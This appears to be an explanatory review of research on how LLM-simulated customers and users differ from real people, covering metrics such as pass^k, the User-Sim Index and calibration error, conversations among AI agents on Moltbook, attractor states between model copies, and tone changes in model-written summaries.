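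The conversation ends when the simulated customer writes a stop marker. The software then gives a reward of 1 if the database is in the correct final state and the service agent's messages contain the required figures, and 0 otherwise. Playing Mei Davis as a cheerful chatterbox affects the reward only if it makes the task easier or harder for the service agent.

Companies need reliable service agents, so Yao and colleagues also report *pass^k*, the chance that a service agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task. If it succeeded in *c* out of *n* attempts, the estimate is

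pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. With six successes in eight attempts, the chance of succeeding once is 75%, but pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%. The attempts differ only in what the two models happen to write. If simulated customers vary less than real ones, pass^k will overstate how consistent the service agent is.

### People in the customer's place

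*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests how realistic simulated customers are by comparing them with people given the same instructions. The researchers recruited 451 people in the United States, in three groups that each covered all 165 tasks, and ran 31 user simulators on the same tasks. The service agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

To compare a simulator's habits with people's, the researchers used the *Dice score*. If *H* is how common a habit is among people and *M* is how common it is in the simulator, then

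Dice = 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*) × 100.

A habit found in 10% of human turns and 30% of simulated turns scores 50 (2 × 10 / 40 × 100), and a perfect match scores 100. The score doesn't show whether the habit is more common in human or simulated turns. It also gives rare habits as much weight as common ones, since 1% against 3% also scores 50.

These are some of the results for GPT-4o, with Dice scores worked out from the percentages:

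| Share of the customer's turns | People | GPT-4o | Dice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% | 7 |
| Polite words, such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% | 48 |
| Uncertainty, such as "maybe" | 7.3% | 14.6% | 67 |
| A change of approach, such as "let's try" | 8.4% | 19.1% | 61 |

Simulated customers also supplied details earlier. In one task, a customer called Daiki Johnson wants to return an air purifier. When the service agent asked for his details, the person playing him typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later answered a question about the order with "I am not sure". GPT-4o, in the same role, wrote full sentences, volunteered that it didn't have the order number, and confirmed the item and the refund method in a single message. GPT-4o finished in three turns and the person in eight.

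On a sample of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini put 43% of its words into its first two turns, compared with 32% for people. This share depends partly on the conversation's length, because two turns are most of a three-turn conversation but a quarter of an eight-turn one. But giving details early can also shorten a conversation, so the effects of early detail and length are hard to separate.

People and simulators also reacted differently to mistakes. When the service agent opened the wrong flight booking, one person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, in the customer's role, apologised, asked for help finding the right booking and told the agent to add bags to another one. Zhou and colleagues found that simulators generally used less accusatory language than people and changed their approach more often.

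This result is less general than the one about politeness. The researchers counted such reactions over all turns, not just those after a mistake, so a simulator could seem calm because the service agent made fewer mistakes with it. On the 50-task sample, GPT-5-mini and people both expressed emotion in 1.3% of turns, but GPT-5-mini changed its approach less often.

### Success and satisfaction

The service agent succeeded 63.6% of the time when the customers were people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" for the agent.

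An average can hide errors that cancel out, so they also calculated a *calibration error*. They sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty, based on the average success rate across all the simulators, and compared the success rates with simulated and human customers at each level:

calibration error = Σ (share of tasks at the level) × |simulated success − human success|.

Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. The service agent succeeds on 90% of the easy tasks with a simulator and 80% with people, and on 40% of the hard tasks with the simulator and 50% with people. The overall success rate is 65% for both, but the calibration error is 0.10.

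The participants also rated the service agent after each conversation, and models rated the same conversations. On average, GPT-5.1 rated the agent 1.11 points higher than people did on how human it seemed, on a three-point scale, and 0.83 points higher on willingness to use it again, on a five-point scale. This is a clear positivity bias that easier conversations can't explain, since people and GPT-5.1 rated the same ones. But GPT-5.1's ratings of whether the agent had completed the task were slightly lower than people's, by 0.15 points.

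Human customers' judgments of success often differed from the automatic reward. They judged 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The inflated success rates therefore show that the benchmark's correct answer is easier to reach with simulated customers, which isn't quite the same as those customers being easier to satisfy.

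### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combine all these measures into a *User-Sim Index* from 0 to 100. It is the average of six scores. Four are average Dice scores for communication style, information, clarification and reactions to errors. The fifth measures agreement with people's ratings, and the sixth is 100 × (1 − calibration error). Here are the scores of the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, and two others:

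| | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | UserLM-8B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 45.1 | 31.5 | 30.8 | 87.4 |
| Information | 86.6 | 84.4 | 50.8 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | 74.5 | 74.6 | 56.8 | 88.0 |
| Reactions to errors | 87.6 | 72.4 | 80.0 | 93.5 |
| Ratings | 74.3 | 73.7 | 67.4 | 97.4 |
| Calibration | 88.1 | 90.4 | 86.0 | 91.9 |
| **User-Sim Index** | **76.0** | **71.2** | **62.0** | **92.7** |

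The scores for people come from comparing the three groups with one another. Newer models weren't reliably better. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, for example, while the much more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

Much of the gap between 76.0 and 92.7 has little to do with how easy the customer is to serve. Communication style accounts for about 42% of it, and that score includes habits such as using long dashes, which don't make a customer easier to serve. Long dashes appeared in 59% of GPT-5-mini's turns on the 50-task sample and 1.7% of people's. On calibration, DeepSeek-V3.1 came close to people, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched them exactly despite an index of only 60.3. For a developer who only wants a realistic success rate, the calibration error is more useful than the index.

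The behavioural scores can also miss serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users ten faults, such as approving broken work, dropping the user's requirements or favouring one service agent over another, and checked whether existing measures gave the faulty simulators lower scores. A behavioural index adapted from the User-Sim Index detected none of the ten, and three other sets of measures detected five or six each. The tasks involved building things like web apps and games, so the index might do better on the customer-service tasks it was designed for.

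Measures based on averages can improve when a simulator gets worse. One of the faults the researchers introduced made the simulator stop too early. The ordinary simulator wrote more turns than real users did, so this fault brought its conversations closer to the human average length. Some scores improved as a result, even though the simulated users were now leaving before they had checked the work.

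### Pleasant customers can make a service agent look worse

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) also compared simulated customers with people on τ-bench, using only the shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the service agent. Its simulated customers were polite too, using words like "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of turns, compared with 19.9% for people. They also asked questions about twice as often as people did.

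But on the hardest tasks, the simulated customers made the service agent look worse. It never succeeded with them, while it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On moderately hard tasks, it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers and 39.0% with people. The calibration error was 15.1 percentage points.

Part of this pattern could be due to how the researchers measured difficulty. They ran each task five times with GPT-4o as both customer and service agent, grouped the tasks by success rate, and then compared people's results with those same rates. A task that succeeds 20% of the time in the long run has about a one-in-three chance of failing all five runs (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) and being grouped with the 0% tasks. People would then do better on it than the simulator had, even if they behaved exactly as the simulator did. Luck is a less likely explanation for the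 gap at 60%, because either good or bad luck can put a task at that level. Running the simulator again on the selected tasks would show how much of the gap at the bottom is real.

When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model playing the customer, the success rate on all 115 shop tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company that changed its simulator between two rounds of testing could easily mistake a nine-point difference for an improvement in its service agent.

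The researchers also examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. The service agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated conversations and 24.5% of the human ones, and the customer alone in 40.0% and 62.2%, respectively. Simulated customers apparently followed their instructions more closely, which could raise success rates without any extra politeness or patience. Someone playing a part may also overlook a line in the instructions, whereas a customer with a real problem usually knows what she wants. The success rates with role-players may therefore be too low, and the gap between them and the simulators too large.

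The simulator was also more misleading for some groups of people than for others. The service agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The calibration errors were 11.7 and 20.3 points, respectively. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. A developer who relied only on the simulator wouldn't see this difference.

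### Customers with something at stake

A model playing a customer can't lose interest in a purchase the way a real customer does, because its instructions specify what the customer wants. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in a conversation, a model read the transcript so far and wrote the customer's next message. Another model then classified the real and simulated messages by how close the customer seemed to buying.

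The simulated messages closely matched those of people who eventually paid. For people who didn't pay, 13.5% of simulated messages showed resistance, compared with 25.1% of real ones, and 40.1% weighed up the offer, compared with 21.9% of real ones. The simulated customers asked about the price when the real ones put the seller off and stopped replying. After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers considered the offer, compared with 45% of real ones, so a test with simulators would make pitching look more effective than it is.

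Chen's main evidence is the contrast between buyers and non-buyers, but even a perfect simulator would show some contrast. A real customer may already know that she can't afford the service, while the simulator has only her profile and what she has written. If it refused as often as real customers do at each point, it would still seem too keen compared with those who later left, and not keen enough compared with those who later paid. The better evidence of a positivity bias is that the simulator was too keen on average.

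That average error shrank to about a fifth of its original size when Chen told the simulator that it could be uninterested, impatient or silent. The contrast between the groups hardly changed, and the simulator now seemed less keen than real buyers. Chen concludes that better prompting doesn't solve the problem. But an accurate simulator that didn't know what the customer was thinking would produce roughly these results, so the instruction may have worked better than Chen suggests.

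*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader record of real behaviour. Its benchmark, OmniBehavior, covers three months of activity by 200 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform with its own shops. Models read a user's profile and history and predict what the user does next, such as liking a video, buying a product or writing to customer service. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.55 out of 100. Human annotators with the same information scored 56.11, so the task is hard for people too.

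In the customer-service conversations, real users were often strongly negative, while the simulated messages were mostly neutral or positive. The researchers call this a "Utopian" tendency and attribute it to alignment training, which includes preference training. The real gap may be larger, because they removed harmful messages such as hate speech from the data, which may have excluded some of the angriest customers.

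Simulators such as Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3 Flash also overestimated users' engagement by 40% to 60%. Real users took actions such as liking or buying on less than 10% of the occasions when they could have. Always predicting "no" would have been right more than 90% of the time, so the overestimates didn't come from defaulting to the safest prediction.

The simulated users were also too much alike. Among real users, behaviour varied about 0.29 times as much within one person as it did between people. Among simulated users, the ratio was 0.7 to 0.87, which made them hard to tell apart. A thousand simulated customers may therefore test a service agent on far fewer than a thousand kinds of behaviour.

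### Models trained to be users

Most user simulators are assistants that a developer has told to act like a customer. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, instead trained models to write the user's side of a conversation. They made one of these models, UserLM-8B, by training the base model Llama 3 8B on 343,951 real ChatGPT conversations from the WildChat collection. It learned to predict the user's next message, or a marker for the end of the conversation, from a short description of what the user wants and the conversation so far.

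In several tests, UserLM-8B behaved much more like real users than GPT-4o did. Its opening messages were about as varied as those of real users. When an assistant suggested doing something else, UserLM-8B kept to its original request 94.65% of the time, compared with 70.95% for GPT-4o. It was also far better at recognising when a real user would have ended the conversation, scoring 63.54 out of 100 against GPT-4o's 1.38. Being unable to leave is a serious fault in a simulated customer, because real customers often give up.

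Naous and colleagues then had the simulators ask a GPT-4o assistant for help with maths and programming. The assistant scored 74.6% when GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8B did. The researchers consider the lower figure more realistic, but they did not have people do the same tasks. UserLM-8B passed on only about 76% of the necessary information, compared with 84.7% for GPT-4o, and it often added demands of its own. Real users also leave out information and add demands, but a poor simulator might do so too often, and the assistant's score would fall whether the simulator was realistic or poor.

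Zhou and colleagues rated the same model, UserLM-8B, much less favourably. Its index of 62.0 tied for 23rd among the 31 simulators, and the three other specialised models they tested also scored below the best general-purpose ones. UserLM-8B gave 4.8 names, numbers and other identifiers per turn, while people gave 2.6, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. Success rates were lower with all four specialised models than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to trouble following complex instructions, not to realism.

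The two sets of findings are compatible because the tasks are very different. Naous and colleagues trained their model on messages from people asking a chatbot for help, and gave it only a general aim. A τ-bench customer has detailed instructions, an account and an order to sort out. UserLM-8B did better than GPT-4o at reacting to errors but much worse at handling information, where the detailed instructions matter most.

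Training on conversations from the right setting may work better. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) reports training small models on real support chats from a telecommunications company. Classifiers easily distinguished gpt-4o-mini's messages from real ones, but messages from a trained model with only half a billion parameters overlapped heavily with real ones. This is good evidence that the small models sound like customers, but they may still not produce a realistic success rate.

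### Training an assistant on the wrong customers

Developers also use simulators to train assistants, which can then learn habits that work only on simulated people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one small assistant with different simulators and kept everything else the same. One simulator was a model told to act as a user, and another was the same model further trained on user messages from WildChat.

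In a study, 283 people worked on a piece of writing and chose between two assistants' replies at each turn. The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator beat the original, untrained version 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. The assistant trained with the simulator based on real users beat the original 58.1% of the time and the role-play-trained assistant 57.3% of the time.

The first assistant's score, as judged by other models, rose from 68.5 to 88.5 with the role-playing simulator it was trained on, but only from 60.9 to 72.9 with the simulator based on real users. A developer who tested it only with the role-playing simulator would have overestimated its improvement. The assistant trained on the more realistic simulator scored 82.5 with that simulator and 88.7 with the role-playing one, which was not used in its training. Training with difficult users evidently prepared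 an assistant for easy ones much better than training with easy users prepared it for difficult ones.

Giving the role-playing simulator a real user's opening message and a persona, such as an impatient user, helped somewhat. On a benchmark of real requests, the resulting assistant beat the original 61.3% of the time, compared with 55.4% for plain role-play and 68.4% for the simulator trained on real users. That benchmark also comes from WildChat, which may have favoured the simulator trained on real users. A larger role-playing model made no clear difference, while a larger model trained on real users raised the win rate to 75.0%.

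Suh and colleagues didn't test customer service, and they found no significant difference on maths and programming, where the user's manner matters less. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) reports a larger gain from personas alone. Its method searches for ways to generate varied personas, including unclear, impatient and secretive ones, that make simulated users behave more like real ones. Annotators took these simulated users for people 80.4% of the time, almost twice as often as ordinary simulators, and agents trained with them had a 23% higher success rate with real people.

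## Conversations among AI agents only

In a customer-service test, the order and the company's policy constrain the conversation. When AI agents talk only to one another, each mostly reads text written by a model, so a small bias in tone or topic could grow as the conversation continues. In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) had agents continue real Reddit discussions to see how such conversations differ from human ones.

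The researchers used 120 posts about entertainment, gaming, relationships and technology. In each of 15 rounds, the software picked an agent at random and showed it the whole thread, and the agent added one comment. GPT-5.2 played every agent. Generic agents had only an instruction to behave like a regular Reddit user. Other agents each had one of 68 personas. Each persona combined an age group, a gender and a writing style taken from real users, and included five real comments as examples. The researchers also scored 485 threads from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Toxicity here is a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how uncivil a comment is.

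| Average | People | Agents with personas | Generic agents | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment score (VADER) | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Toxicity | 0.108 | 0.035 | 0.028 | 0.013 |
| Words per comment | 34 | 36 | 79 | 68 |
| Similarity between comments | 0.225 | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.321 |

In the simulated chatrooms, the agents' longer turns may have inflated both their VADER scores and their similarity. Here the agents with personas wrote only two words more than people on average, so length can't explain why their sentiment score was 0.08 higher and their comments were twice as alike. Length may explain some of the difference between the two kinds of agent, so the table may overstate how much the personas themselves made the comments more varied and less cheerful.

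The agents and the people also responded to the same posts, which makes this a fairer comparison than the one with crowd workers. The remaining difference is that people choose whether to comment, and annoyed readers may be more likely to do so, while an agent had to write something whenever the software picked it.

### Starting with human comments

Some threads began with the post alone and others with the first 5, 15 or 25 human comments. If the opening of a thread strongly influenced what followed, agents that had read 25 human comments should have sounded much more like people than agents that had read only the post.

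Starting the agents with 25 human comments, rather than the post alone, moved their tone closer to people's, but it's hard to say how far. The comments lowered the sentiment score by 0.074 for generic agents and 0.049 for agents with personas, and raised toxicity by 0.012 for both. Only the rise in toxicity for generic agents was statistically significant (p = 0.024), and it closed about 15% of the toxicity gap between those agents and people.

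Chakraborty and colleagues call these changes small relative to the gaps, which is true of toxicity. For sentiment, however, a fall of 0.049 is more than half the average gap for agents with personas, although the estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. The table's similarity scores are averages over threads that began with 0, 5 or 15 human comments, so the agents' comments were twice as alike as people's even though many of the threads gave them human examples to follow.

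The design doesn't separate primacy from recency. When the first agent arrives, the human comments are both the start of the thread and the most recent part of it. By the last round, agents have added 14 comments after them.

Reading similar posts from AI agents doesn't necessarily make people's own posts more alike. In a second experiment, 221 students discussed Thanksgiving in nine threads, six of which included AI agents. The average similarity between the students' own posts was 0.40 without agents and about 0.30 with them. This is weak evidence because each condition had only three threads.

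### A social network of agents

Moltbook opened in January 2026 with a design copied from Reddit. Goyal, Pal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Social Simulacra in the Wild* that a person registers an agent and usually writes a prompt that sets its identity, interests and style. The agent then checks the site on a schedule and posts, comments and votes without a person approving each action.

Studies describe Moltbook's tone quite differently. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (Ting, Minetaki and colleagues, 2026) found a constructive community with hardly any negativity. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) found mostly neutral posts in the site's first 12 days. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) also found mostly neutral posts over a little more than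 three months, but more mixed sentiment in the comments.

| What the researchers classified | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts: Brach's 12 days, about 230,000 | 13.9% | 66.6% | 19.5% |
| Posts: Ben chaabane's archive, 2.9 million | 8.0% | 79.8% | 12.2% |
| Posts: Ting's sample, 3,050 | 8.1% | 54.4% | 37.4% |
| Comments: Ben chaabane's archive, 1.5 million | 19.6% | 53.8% | 26.6% |
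| Comments: Ting's sample, 5,839 | 5.4% | 45.8% | 48.8% |

Part of the disagreement comes from mixing posts with comments. In both studies that classified the two separately, comments were more often positive. Many posts aren't really conversation. Brach and colleagues found that creating crypto tokens was one of the main topics, and such posts have little tone. In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that positive emotion in 122,438 early posts appeared mainly in greetings and introductions, so a sample with many newcomers would look more positive.

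The classifiers matter at least as much. Ben chaabane and colleagues tested four of them on 300 posts and comments that people had labelled. The best matched the human labels 84% of the time and the worst 39%, barely better than guessing among three labels. Brach and colleagues appear to have used the worst one for the shares in the table. A second, emotion classifier also supports their general conclusion. It labelled 72.8% of the posts as neutral, 10.4% as curious and 0.03% as angry.

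Ting and colleagues' figures are the least reliable. Limits on access to the site reduced their sample to less than a third of the posts they had planned to collect. They left the sentiment analysis to an AI agent and describe its method only as sorting text into positive, negative and neutral. If the agent judged the tone itself, its positivity bias could have raised the counts.

### Flat and positive at once

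Goyal and colleagues compared five Moltbook communities with Reddit communities of the same name, including "philosophy", "trading" and "offmychest", where people write about personal troubles. They describe the agents' language as "emotionally flattened". Chakraborty and colleagues found Moltbook more positive than Reddit, which is compatible with that description.

In comments, positive-emotion words made up 4.3% of the text on Moltbook and 5.3% on Reddit, while negative-emotion words made up 1.0% and 2.3%, respectively. The agents on Moltbook used fewer emotional words of both kinds, but their comments were more positive on balance, with about four positive words for every negative one, compared with about two on Reddit.

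Comment length adds to the difference. Moltbook comments averaged 74 words and Reddit comments 45, so a typical Moltbook comment had roughly 3.2 positive words, compared with 2.4 on Reddit, even though a smaller share of its words were positive. The extra positive words raise the comment's VADER score, as the agents' longer turns probably raised theirs in the chatrooms.

Polite words were 68% rarer in Moltbook comments than in Reddit comments, so cheerful politeness alone does not explain the flatness. Simulated customers, by contrast, use far more polite words than people do. The agents also wrote "I" about half as often as Reddit users did in comments. The emotional and social differences were especially large in "offmychest", so a researcher who used such agents to study how people discuss their troubles would miss much of the distress that people express.

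### The people behind the agents

These findings don't show what models do when left alone, because people set up the agents. Goyal and colleagues had no information about each agent's model or prompt, and they cite research finding that only a minority of the agents were really autonomous. Brach and colleagues cite evidence that activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, which suggests that people triggered much of the posting. An operator can also set up an agent to advertise a token or play a prophet, so this behavior can appear without any drift.

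In Goyal and colleagues' sample, the top 1% of agents also produced 47.7% of the content, compared with 13.5% for the top 1% of Reddit users. Limiting how much each author could contribute didn't remove the differences in language. Moltbook's communities seemed more alike than Reddit's, mainly because they shared authors. A classifier that guessed which community a text came from was right 60.3% of the time on Moltbook and 74.1% on Reddit, but its accuracy on Moltbook rose to 80.2% without the third of agents who posted in more than one community.

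The same doubt applies to the subjects agents choose. Chakraborty and colleagues found that people discussed particular films, gadgets and dates, while Moltbook agents often turned the same broad areas into discussions of AI identity or meaning. Conversation among models may drift toward those subjects. But Moltbook is presented as a site for AI agents, and an agent whose prompt identifies it as an AI agent has an obvious subject from the start.

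### Do replies pass the tone on?

Negative posts on Moltbook received 1.54 comments on average, compared with 0.43 for neutral posts and 0.38 for positive ones. The gap may be partly due to missing comments in the archive that Ben chaabane and colleagues used. The archive holds 1.5 million comments from more than three months, while Brach and colleagues collected 2.2 million from the first 12 days alone, so many must be missing. If the archive recorded comments more fully for some kinds of post than others, the ratio could be wrong.

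Most replies to negative messages were neutral. These are the shares for each kind of message, whether a post or a comment:

| Tone of the message | Negative replies | Neutral replies | Positive replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 29.7% | 53.4% | 17.0% |
| Neutral | 17.4% | 55.6% | 27.0% |
| Positive | 11.3% | 43.6% | 45.1% |

Results from Ben chaabane and colleagues suggest that agents are more likely than usual to reply negatively to negative messages and positively to positive ones, although the researchers conclude that agents neutralise negativity. Neutral replies are about as common after negative messages as they are overall. When the researchers shuffled the replies at random, 53.7% of the replies to negative messages were neutral, almost exactly the real figure. Shuffling also reduced the share of negative replies to these messages from 29.7% to 19.6% and raised the share of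 positive replies from 17.0% to 26.7%.

The table also gives a rough value for the carry-over of tone from one turn to the next. If negative counts as −1, neutral as 0 and positive as 1, the average reply scores −0.13 after a negative message, 0.10 after a neutral one and 0.34 after a positive one. Each step up in the message's tone therefore raises the reply's score by about 0.23. With a carry-over of 0.23, a difference in tone would shrink to about 5% of its size after two replies. The final rise in tone would be only 1.3 times the rise from a single reply (1 / (1 − 0.23)), compared with five times for the invented value of 0.8.

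The true figure could be higher or lower. Classifier errors hide some of the connection between messages and replies. Shared subjects exaggerate it, since a post about a security failure and a calm reply may both contain words like "attack". A few very active agents also contribute, and without the most active 10%, 23.5% of replies to negative messages were negative.

Whatever its exact size, the carry-over didn't make threads more cheerful as they went on. Among direct replies to posts, 27.7% were positive, compared with 19.2% of replies further down the threads. Tone has little chance to build up on Moltbook anyway, because most comments reply directly to a post and get no replies themselves.

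### Two copies of one model

A long conversation between two copies of the same model gives a small bias many more chances to grow. Ko and Geiping (2026) recount the best-known case in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*. In 2025, Anthropic reported that copies of Claude Opus 4 left to talk to each other drifted into what it called a "spiritual bliss" state. In about 90% or more of the conversations, they began with philosophy, moved on to thanking each other, and ended with symbols and hardly any ordinary words.

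Some later models do this too. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, ran 60-message conversations between copies of the same model, testing seven models. The copies had no task and a prompt that left them free to explore, and each conversation opened with "Hello!" Qwen3 235B, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash began using spiritual or symbolic language before the halfway point and kept using it. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

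Claude Sonnet 4.5 drifted in long conversations even though post-training had made its internal activity before single replies more "brooding" and less "enthusiastic", so the tone of one reply is evidently a poor guide to where a long conversation will go. Claude Haiku 4.5, from the same developer, behaved differently, so the drift isn't simply a company's house style.

The method may make the drift look more orderly than it was. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted stretches of each conversation into six stages, from opening exchanges to symbolic language. The researchers took these stages from earlier work on such conversations, and a judge limited to them can't record that a conversation developed in some other way.

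Lopez-Sola and colleagues also gave the models an 18-question survey about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. Before any conversation, the eight models they surveyed scored below the human average on all four scales, so models that write cheerfully can still rate the world less favorably than people do. The six models that retook the survey after talking with a copy of themselves scored higher on every scale. But the prompt that set up the conversation raised the scores somewhat on its own, and most scores also rose after conversations that never became spiritual, so the agents' praise for each other can't fully explain the increase.

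### Is mutual reinforcement shown or inferred?

The usual explanation for the drift is that each copy responds a little more warmly than the other did, and the increases add up. Ko and Geiping mention this as a possible mechanism and credit it to the writer Scott Alexander. Other explanations also fit the transcripts.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each agent keeps 0.9 of the previous turn's tone and adds 0.05. After a neutral opening, the tone at turn *t* is

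0.5 × (1 − 0.9^*t*).

An agent that ignored its partner and simply became warmer as the transcript got longer, following the same formula, would produce an identical curve. It might do this because it has run out of things to discuss and the likely next step is to say thank you, or because it is continuing the style of its own earlier turns. Conversations between copies of one model can't distinguish this drift from a response to the partner, since both speakers would change in the same way at the same time. The warmer tone of larger groups in the simulated chatrooms is ambiguous for the same reason.

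Pairing different models gives better evidence. Ko and Geiping had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics, such as the death penalty and school uniforms, for 20 turns. One agent was for the proposal and the other against it. Another model scored every turn for traits such as flattery, which here means praise of the partner or the conversation. The effect of model A on model B is

B's average flattery when paired with A − B's average flattery when paired with itself.

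Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 increased their partners' flattery the most, and models that flattered more when talking to copies of themselves tended to have this effect on others. Claude Haiku 4.5 made its partners comment more on the conversation itself. Since B is the same model in both terms, its own habits can't explain the difference, so the partner's messages must have contributed to it.

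That establishes influence but not mutual reinforcement, in which two warm models would each become warmer because of the other. The scores are averages over all 20 turns, so they don't show whether flattery kept growing or settled at a slightly higher level straight away.

Another of Ko and Geiping's measures looks more like compromise. They compared the final turns of two models as embeddings, first when each had debated its own copy and then when they had debated each other:

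contraction = 1 − (distance after debating each other) / (distance after debating copies).

The average over 17 pairs was 23.6%, so the models ended up closer together but still distinct. Some of that closeness can be explained without any influence on style, because two speakers in one conversation finish on the same point, while speakers in separate conversations may not. Most models moved part of the way towards where their partner usually ended up, but they also shifted in other directions, so the result wasn't a simple average of the two.

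Opinions didn't become steadily more extreme either. When copies of a model discussed a topic without assigned sides, their support for the proposal settled at a level particular to that model. Tone could still follow a different pattern, since a model may have a firmer default on the death penalty than on how warmly to thank its partner.

The idea that agents reinforce each other's tone is therefore still an inference. Moltbook and the mixed debates show that agents take on some of their partners' tone, and the conversations between copies show that warmth can grow, but none of these studies shows that adopting a partner's tone causes that growth. A direct test would let two copies talk while software rewrote one copy's messages in a flat tone, with the same content, before the other read them. If the copy reading the flat messages still drifted into gratitude, the drift wouldn't require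 a warm partner. If the drift stopped, the partner's warmth would be necessary, and changing one agent in a pair could be enough to prevent it.

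## Summaries of interviews and reviews

Few researchers will read every transcript from a large simulation. A model can summarise each conversation for them, but it can also add its own biases. If it omits the hardware-shop owner's brief remark about deliveries, a researcher who reads only the summary will think the owner had no reservations.

*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan et al., 2025) measured how often summaries change the tone of a text and how often they favour its opening. The four models tested, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3-mini, are now old. Each summarised 1,000 interviews from CNN and NPR and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. People produced the source texts, so the experiment tests the summariser separately from any bias in a simulation.

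For tone, GPT-4o-mini labelled every source and every summary as positive, neutral or negative. The *framing-change score* is

(summaries with a different label from their source) / (all summaries).

For position, the researchers cut each source into three equal parts and compared the summary's embedding with that of each part. The *primacy score* is the share of summaries for which

similarity to the first third > similarity to the middle third + 0.05.

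Averaged over the four models and both kinds of text, the framing-change score was 21.86% and the primacy score was 5.94%.

### Which way the tone moves

A changed label isn't necessarily a more positive one. These are the changes for GPT-3.5-turbo, as percentages of all its summaries:

| Change from source to summary | Interviews | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative to neutral | 11.2 | 3.9 |
| Neutral to positive | 2.9 | 2.6 |
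| Negative to positive | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| **All upward changes** | **14.2** | **7.9** |
| Positive to neutral | 1.9 | 7.4 |
| Neutral to negative | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Positive to negative | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| **All downward changes** | **10.6** | **8.1** |

On interviews, all four models moved upwards more often than downwards, by 1.3 to 6.6 percentage points. On reviews, three of the models moved in each direction almost equally often, while Phi-3-mini moved downwards more than twice as often as upwards.

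There could still be a positivity bias despite these totals, because they depend on how many sources started with each label. As an invented example, suppose 70% of the reviews were positive and 20% negative. GPT-3.5-turbo would then have turned about 11% of the positive reviews neutral (7.4 / 70) and about 20% of the negative ones (3.9 / 20). It would have softened criticism almost twice as often as praise, even though the table seems to show the opposite. Dividing each change by the number of sources that started with that label would show whether this happened.

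The judge's mistakes could also explain many of the changes. GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the customers' star ratings for 92% of a sample of 500 reviews. If it mislabelled 8% of sources and 8% of summaries independently, about 15% of the pairs would get different labels even if no summary changed the tone (1 − 0.92² ≈ 0.15). Three of the four models scored between 14.5% and 16.0% on reviews. The judge would tend to mislabel a review and its summary in the same way, so the share of false changes is probably lower than 15%. Even so, these scores are weak evidence that the summaries changed the tone.

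A change in sentiment label from review to summary may sometimes be an improvement. In one example, a customer calls a tablet fun and useful, complains about its storage, speakers and battery, and decides to return it. The judge labelled the review neutral and GPT-3.5-turbo's summary negative. The summary keeps some of the praise, most of the complaints and the decision to return the tablet, so it would hardly mislead a shopper.

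Other studies disagree about the direction too. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* linked preference training to a drift towards neutral sentiment. Three people also compared 50 pairs of summaries for the study and found the ones written after preference training more neutral. The paper's explanation is less convincing. It attributes the drift mainly to the penalty for moving away from the starting model, because the spread of sentiment scores was narrowest when the penalty was strongest. But that penalty should keep the summaries close to the starting model's, which had the widest spread.

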